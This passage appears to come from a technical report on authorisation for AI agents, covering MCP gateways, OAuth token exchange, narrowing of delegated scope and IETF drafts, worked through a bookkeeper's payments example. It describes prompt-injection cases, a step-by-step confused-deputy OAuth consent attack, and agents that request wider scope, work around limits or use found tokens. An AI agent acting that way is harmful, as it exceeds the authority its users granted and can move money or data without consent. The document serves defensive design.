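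The gateway must also keep its own log, because the accounting system's log still attributes every payment to the service account. If the accounting system has a free-text field, the gateway can write a request number there so an investigator can match the two logs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that a gateway refuse any action it can't record. This keeps the log complete, but if the log's storage fails, every agent stops.

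Finally, a gateway can only enforce useful rules if the tools are narrow. It can easily distinguish "list invoices" from "pay invoice". But if the server offers a single tool that runs any database command, the gateway has to determine what each command would do, and it faces the same difficulties as Claude Code's classifier. Padilla found 687 tools on public servers that could run shell commands without access controls. An agent with permission to use such a tool can do anything the server's account can do.

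### How a gateway becomes a confused deputy

Like Hardy's compiler, a gateway has authority that its callers lack. If it attaches the key to every call from a signed-in user, a trainee can make payments through it. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider the gateway's check before it attaches the key to be the crucial step.

Neither this check nor the double check on user and agent stops a planted instruction from leading the payments agent to pay the wrong supplier. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool's output. The bookkeeper may catch the payment at approval if the request shows the recipient clearly. A limit on recipients would catch it without relying on anyone's attention.

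OAuth creates another version of the problem when an MCP server acts as a go-between for another company's service. The server may use one fixed client ID there, which identifies the server whichever agent is calling. MCP's security guidance describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. A user connects a legitimate agent and approves the server's access to the service. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
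2. The attacker registers a malicious client with the MCP server and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks it. The service recognises the server's client ID and the cookie, so it doesn't ask for approval again.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access as the user.

The service had approval on record for the server and could not tell that a different client was now behind it. MCP requires such servers to get the user's consent for each new client before they contact the service. The arrangement that makes the attack possible is common. Of 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, all let new clients register themselves, and 81 also acted as clients of another service. Some of those 81 may not be vulnerable, because the attack also needs the fixed ID, the remembered approval and the missing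 consent step.

A gateway also concentrates risk, because an attacker who takes it over may get every key it holds. The firm can limit the damage from some failures by storing two keys, one that can only read invoices and one that can also pay them. If the gateway uses the read-only key for the reporting agent and mistakenly forwards a payment request from that agent, the accounting system will refuse it. Where a service can issue short-lived credentials, Thakker recommends that the gateway obtain one limited to each call. Many services offer only one kind of static key, so only the gateway's own check keeps the two agents' permissions separate there.

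## OAuth delegation tokens: passing limited authority from user to agent to sub-agent

A gateway can keep agents apart only if each request shows which agent is calling and for whom. This gets harder when one agent hands part of its task to another, because both the user's name and the agent's must be passed along. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for token exchange, RFC 8693 by Jones and colleagues, can carry both names through several handovers. Engineers have since proposed several additions for AI agents.

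### One payment through two agents

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an orchestrating agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The orchestrator picks out the invoices that are due and asks a payments agent to pay them. The payments agent then calls an outside payments service. Each agent has its own credential. The firm runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens that the payments service trusts.

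1. The bookkeeper signs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that identifies the bookkeeper.
2. The orchestrator sends the server this token, to show whom it is acting for, together with a token that identifies the orchestrator itself. The server checks both and returns a new token for use with the payments agent.
3. The orchestrator sends its request and the new token to the payments agent.
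4. The payments agent makes an exchange of its own. It sends the server the token it has just received and one that identifies itself, and gets back a token for use at the payments service.
5. The payments service checks this last token and decides whether to pay.

| | Sign-in token | Orchestrator's token | Payments agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended recipient (aud) | Authorisation server | Payments agent | Payments service |
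| User (sub) | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Current agent (act) | None | Orchestrator | Payments agent |
| Earlier agent (act inside act) | None | None | Orchestrator |

Without its issuer, dates and signature, the last token looks like this:

```
{
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "scope": "pay-suppliers",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
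  }
}
```

The abbreviations `aud`, `sub` and `act` stand for audience, subject and actor. Each exchange keeps the same subject and puts the previous actor inside the new one, so the latest agent is always on the outside. The payments service can now check what the bookkeeper and the payments agent may each do.

Under OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones et al.), an agent requesting a token on a user's behalf may include a second token that identifies the agent, but this is optional. If a bookkeeper's agent leaves it out, the exchange produces impersonation, and the payments service receives only the bookkeeper's name. If the agent includes it, the server still decides whether to issue a token with both names. The same request can therefore leave a record of the agent at one company and none at another.

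Each agent also needs its own credential, because token exchange can't separate two agents that share one.

The bookkeeper's sign-in token can include a field called "may_act", which identifies a party that may act for the bookkeeper. If the field lists only the orchestrator, the server can refuse an exchange by any other agent. This works only if the server verifies who is asking. The standard lets each firm decide whether to do so, but Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who gets hold of a token can trade it for others. At PocketOS, the agent used the token it found directly. If the exchange is unprotected, an agent could also trade a stray token for access to more services.

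### How authority should narrow

Each handover should also leave the next agent with no more authority than the agent before it had. If U is the set of things the user may do, and G₁ to Gₙ are the grants at each handover, then

effective scope = U ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ.

This extends the check on Microsoft's network from one handover to any number. Another handover can only shrink the result or leave it unchanged.

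Suppose the bookkeeper lets the orchestrator pay up to $2,000 at a time. The payments agent, misled by a planted instruction, then sends the server a request for a $5,000 limit and permission to change suppliers' bank details.

| | Actions | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's rights (U) | Read invoices, pay suppliers, issue refunds, change bank details | $10,000 |
| Grant to the orchestrator (G₁) | Read invoices, pay suppliers, issue refunds | $2,000 |
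| Payments agent's request (G₂) | Pay suppliers, change bank details | $5,000 |
| Effective scope | Pay suppliers | $2,000 |

The bookkeeper is allowed to do everything the payments agent asked for, so checking only the user's rights would allow the whole request. Only G₁ rules out the larger payments and the change of bank details.

An OAuth scope is a list of short strings, and each service defines what they mean. If the payments service writes the two limits as "pay-2000" and "pay-5000", a server that only looks for strings common to both lists finds none and refuses even a $100 payment. To apply the rule correctly, the server must be programmed to treat the larger permission as including the smaller one.

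Jones and colleagues explain that a token for several scopes at several services grants every scope at every service. If the orchestrator needs to read from the accounting system and write to the payments service, a single token for both jobs would also let it write to the accounting system and read from the payments service. Two separate tokens would grant only the access it needs.

The standard doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues say it may be, and they suggest restricted scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse. But a server can follow their rules and still give the payments agent its $5,000 limit.

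*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed addition to the standard, tells servers to reduce the scope and cites section 4 of RFC 8693 as the source of this requirement. That section only defines token fields and contains no such requirement, so developers still have to invent the rule.

Even a server that narrows authority correctly does so only when it issues the new token. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't generally cancel the second. Suppose the payments agent gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and the bookkeeper withdraws permission at 10:05. The agent can keep paying suppliers for another 55 minutes, unless the firm has built its own way to cancel every token derived from the first.

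The standard's examples include one token that lasts an hour and another that lasts a minute. A minute seems better for payments, because the agent must return to the server for each batch, and the server can check the permission again.

### Three ways to lose the limit

In each of the failures below, the payments service receives a valid token or login and has no technical reason to refuse it.

| What happens | User on the request | Agent on the request | What the payments agent can do |
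|---|---|---|---|
| Correct exchange | Bookkeeper | Payments agent | Pay suppliers up to $2,000 |
| Orchestrator's token forwarded | Bookkeeper | Orchestrator | Read invoices, pay suppliers and issue refunds, up to $2,000 |
| Service account used | None | Perhaps the payments agent | Whatever the account allows |
| Wider request granted | Bookkeeper | Payments agent | Pay suppliers and change bank details, up to $5,000 |

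Forwarding the orchestrator's token to the payments agent saves a token exchange. The payments service should reject a token meant only for the payments agent, but the standard allows a token to cover several recipients, and a developer might request one that works at both. The payments agent then uses the orchestrator's token unchanged. This lets it issue refunds, which were never part of its job, and its actions appear in the log as the orchestrator's.

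OAuth already has a defence against this, which McGuinness includes in the proposal. The token contains a fingerprint of the current agent's cryptographic key, and the agent must prove with each request that it has the key. A copied token is therefore useless without the key. But the protection is optional, and it fails if both agents can read the same key file.

The payments agent can also bypass the delegation chain. If its developer finds token exchange troublesome and gives the agent a service account at the payments service, the bookkeeper's rights no longer limit what the agent can pay.

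Under McGuinness's rules, a server handling a token exchange must not replace the user with somebody else or silently drop the agent's name. If the server can't preserve the chain, it must reject the request. These rules don't help here because the agent never asks for an exchange. A service can announce that delegated requests must identify their actor in McGuinness's format, but that requirement doesn't cover requests that aren't delegated. To keep the agent from bypassing delegation, the payments service would have to refuse supplier payments from the service account, or the firm would have to take the account away from the agent.

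If the payments agent asks for more authority than the orchestrator had, the authorisation server has to catch it, because the payments service can't. The nested "act" fields in the final token identify the earlier agents but don't include their scopes, so the token shows that the orchestrator was involved but not that its limit was $2,000.

The server can grant less than the agent requested, in which case it must report what it granted. When a service refuses a request because of which agent is asking, McGuinness says it should not return "insufficient_scope", because that error suggests trying again with a broader scope. Agents in Davidovich and colleagues' experiments often kept working around limits they didn't recognise as policy, so an agent that receives this error seems likely to request a broader scope.

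### Earlier agents count only as history

Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors nested in the token are "informational only".

This affects any limit meant to apply to a whole chain of agents. Suppose the firm wants to block any payment above $500 if the request passed through an agent that reads the open web, because a web page might have planted the request. One request comes through the orchestrator, which reads only the firm's own records. Another comes through a research agent that browses suppliers' websites. Both final tokens have the bookkeeper as the user, the payments agent as the current actor and the same scope. They differ only in the nested actor, which the payments service can log but can't use to decide access, so it has to treat the two requests alike.

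The firm can still enforce its rule by applying it at an earlier exchange. When the research agent makes its own exchange, it is the current actor, so the server may consider its identity and give it a token limited to $500. If no later exchange widens the scope, no agent further down the chain can pay more. The token's scope carries the limit to the payments service, so nobody has to examine the history. Chain-wide limits therefore depend on narrowing, which the standard leaves optional.

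Other limits depend on comparing actors, so a smaller scope can't express them. For example, a firm may want one agent to propose a payment and a different one to approve it. McGuinness allows servers and services to consider earlier actors under their own local policy, but says other companies can't be expected to do the same. This is hard to reconcile with the ban in RFC 8693, which McGuinness doesn't explicitly lift. The exception could work where one firm runs the agents, the server and the service, but an outside payments company might reasonably follow the ban and ignore earlier actors.

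McGuinness does require one check on the whole chain. Every server must set a maximum number of actors and reject any longer chain, and it may not shorten the history to make the chain fit. Software for chains that cross several companies should support at least four actors. The maximum would eventually stop two agents that kept delegating to each other, although the proposal has no rule for detecting such loops.

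### Permission to appoint another agent

The right to make a payment is different from the right to let someone else make it. The bookkeeper may be happy to let the orchestrator pay suppliers but not to let it pass that right to an agent from an unknown company. A scope such as "pay-suppliers" doesn't specify whether the orchestrator may pass the right on.

The "may_act" field covers only the next handover. It identifies who may act for the bookkeeper but doesn't specify whether that agent may appoint another. McGuinness also forbids servers from copying the field into the new token. At the second exchange, the server therefore needs another basis for accepting the payments agent, such as a registered grant, a record of consent or a policy rule.

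McGuinness requires the server to confirm that a new agent may act for the user. In the example, the server checks whether the payments agent may act for the bookkeeper, but it doesn't have to check whether the orchestrator was allowed to choose that agent. The firm could add this check by recording separately what each agent may do and what it may pass on.

| Agent | May do | May pass on |
|---|---|---|
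| Orchestrator | Read invoices, pay suppliers, issue refunds | Pay suppliers |
| Payments agent | Pay suppliers | Nothing |

If P₁ is the set of permissions the orchestrator may pass on, the payments agent's effective scope becomes U ∩ G₁ ∩ P₁ ∩ G₂. The orchestrator can still issue refunds, but no agent it appoints can. The payments agent can't appoint other agents, so the chain ends there even if the server's maximum would allow more.

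Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the last column. An agent may be good at paying invoices but poor at judging which other agents to trust, so a good record with payments is weak evidence that it should be allowed to delegate them.

### The proposals and their status

The proposals for agents are mostly Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless renewed. Anyone can submit one, so a draft by an individual doesn't have the IETF's endorsement.

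*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft that has now expired, covers delegation from the user to the first agent. An application requesting the user's approval would have to identify the agent that needs access, and the agent would have to authenticate itself before the application received a token. A service could also trigger the request when the agent first tries to use it, so the user would decide when the need arises instead of approving a long list of permissions beforehand.

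McGuinness focuses on the later handovers and on using one format in several kinds of token. Each agent's name must come with the name of the organisation or system that assigned it, because two companies may both have an agent called "payments-agent". The token should also specify whether an actor is an AI agent or ordinary software. This would let a payments service enforce a rule such as "no AI agent may change bank details" without a list of every agent. If the type is missing, a service with such rules should apply the stricter policy for unknown actors.

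*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends a different kind of token, the transaction token, which is short-lived and accompanies a request as it passes between services inside one organisation. Raut adds an "agentic_ctx" field that identifies the first and current agents and counts the handovers. A central service replaces the token each time a new agent takes over.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where gaps remain, but proposes no new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, which may help their advice reach widely used products. According to minutes by Stride and Richer (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026), Kasselman told a June meeting that AI is software, that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols for it, and that they need to solve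 identity before they can reason about authorisation.

| Proposal | Version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-behalf-of draft, by Thilina and Dissanayaka | 25 August 2025 | Expired and archived |
| Actor profile, by McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | Individual draft; this version's term ended on 1 November |
| Transaction tokens for agents, by Raut | 22 May 2026 | Individual draft; this version's term ended on 23 November |
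| General agent draft, by Kasselman and colleagues | 6 July 2026 | Adopted by an IETF working group, which replaced it with a draft of its own |

The general draft has gone furthest in the IETF's process. A group that works on identities for software running across several systems has adopted it, which means the group has agreed to work on the document. The text can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard, if it ever does.

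The actor profile and the transaction tokens use the "act" field in incompatible ways. In McGuinness's actor profile, the outer actor is always the agent making the current request. In Raut's transaction tokens, the field keeps the agent that obtained the original access token, and only "agentic_ctx" changes at later handovers. If the orchestrator obtained that token and the payments agent is now making the request, the actor profile lists the payments agent as the outer actor, while the transaction token still has the orchestrator in "act".

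| Field | Actor profile | Transaction tokens for agents |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| act | Payments agent, with the orchestrator inside | Orchestrator |
| agentic_ctx | Not used | Payments agent as the current agent |

A service built for the actor profile would wrongly treat the orchestrator in Raut's token as the current agent. If the orchestrator may issue refunds and the payments agent may not, the service could then let the payments agent issue one. A firm that uses both formats needs to translate between them, and its services have to identify which format each token uses.

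Raut's proposal can also reintroduce identity collapse. It recommends a registry of agents, but a firm without one may identify the current agent by its client ID, the name under which an application is registered with the authorisation server. McGuinness points out that several agents may run behind one registration. They then share a client ID, so "agentic_ctx" doesn't distinguish them.

The abstracts of the four proposals report no results from deployments. Thilina and Dissanayaka claim that their method makes actions easier to audit. This is plausible because the token would identify the agent, but they present it as a benefit of the design, not a finding. The evidence from Microsoft's network covers only a single handover from user to agent, so it can't show whether limits on authority hold across longer chains. A useful trial would measure how many requests reach a service with both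 the user's and the agent's names, how many new tokens grant more authority than the ones they replace, and how long agents can keep working after a user withdraws permission.

### Trusting another company's record

The chain of names is only as reliable as the server that signed the latest token. McGuinness warns that a nested actor's presence doesn't prove that anyone checked it independently. If the firm's authorisation server mistakenly records the orchestrator instead of the research agent, the signed mistake looks as trustworthy as a correct entry.

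This may be acceptable within one firm, because the firm runs the server, but it becomes harder when a request passes between companies. In McGuinness's example, a traveller asks an agent to book a business trip, and the request goes from the employer to a booking company and then to the booking company's internal services. Each company issues a new token that it controls, and the traveller remains the user throughout. The booking company has to decide whether to trust the employer's server to identify its agents, and which of those agents may act for which employees. A shared token format lets the companies exchange this information, but they still have to agree on the policy.

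A companion draft, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), would have actors sign proofs of their own steps. This version expires on 5 January 2027. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) offers a choice between a declared history and a verified one, and between showing the whole path, part of it or only the actor. A signature could make it harder to insert a false step, but it wouldn't show that the agent had a good reason for a step it took, because a misled agent signs with the same key.

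A company may also want to hide which internal agents handled a request. McGuinness lets a server withhold earlier actors when a service queries it about a token, but only if the server marks the history as incomplete. A service that only logs the history may accept the partial record, but one that uses earlier actors in a security decision must reject the request.

### Requests that a valid token can't vouch for

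The payments service can verify that the bookkeeper delegated authority to the orchestrator, but not that the bookkeeper wrote the latest message to it. Suppose the orchestrator keeps a token for the bookkeeper and takes requests in the staff chat. Somebody changes their display name to the bookkeeper's and asks for a payment to a new supplier. If the orchestrator accepts this person as the bookkeeper, it makes the usual token exchange, and the payments service receives a genuine token with the bookkeeper as the user. Every intersection is computed correctly, but U is the bookkeeper's rights instead of the requester's.

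The harness can prevent this, as with the payslips in Copilot Studio, by taking the requester's identity from a verified sign-in and obtaining a token for that person each time. This doesn't work if the agent keeps one long-lived token for its owner and relies on the model to identify the speaker, or if the impostor has stolen the bookkeeper's login.

An agent that operates a web browser can also acquire authority that nobody meant to give it. OAuth normally obtains the user's consent through a web page with a button to allow access, and an agent working in a browser where the user is signed in can press that button itself. Suppose a bookkeeper asks such an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and it follows instructions on a web page to connect an outside application to the bookkeeper's mailbox. The mail provider records the bookkeeper's consent and issues a valid token, even though the task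 didn't involve the mailbox.

Narrowing offers no protection, because the new grant starts a separate chain from the bookkeeper's full rights instead of continuing the existing one. Identifying the agent on the consent page, as Thilina and Dissanayaka propose, wouldn't help much either if the agent is the one reading the page.

A gate in the harness could block approvals of new access unless the task called for both the service and the permission involved. For a price comparison, it would block all of them. The mail provider could also ask for confirmation on the bookkeeper's phone, which the agent can't operate. Requests to connect a new application should be rare enough for the bookkeeper to read each one.

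Tokens also don't restrict the information that agents pass to each other. The bookkeeper is allowed to read staff salaries, and so is the orchestrator when it works for the bookkeeper. If the orchestrator copies those salaries into its message to the payments agent, the payments agent has them, even though its own token wouldn't have let it fetch them. The authorisation server narrowed the payments agent's permissions correctly, but the message didn't pass through it. To enforce the limit, the harness would also have to check the message and remove anything the payments agent couldn't have fetched with its own token.
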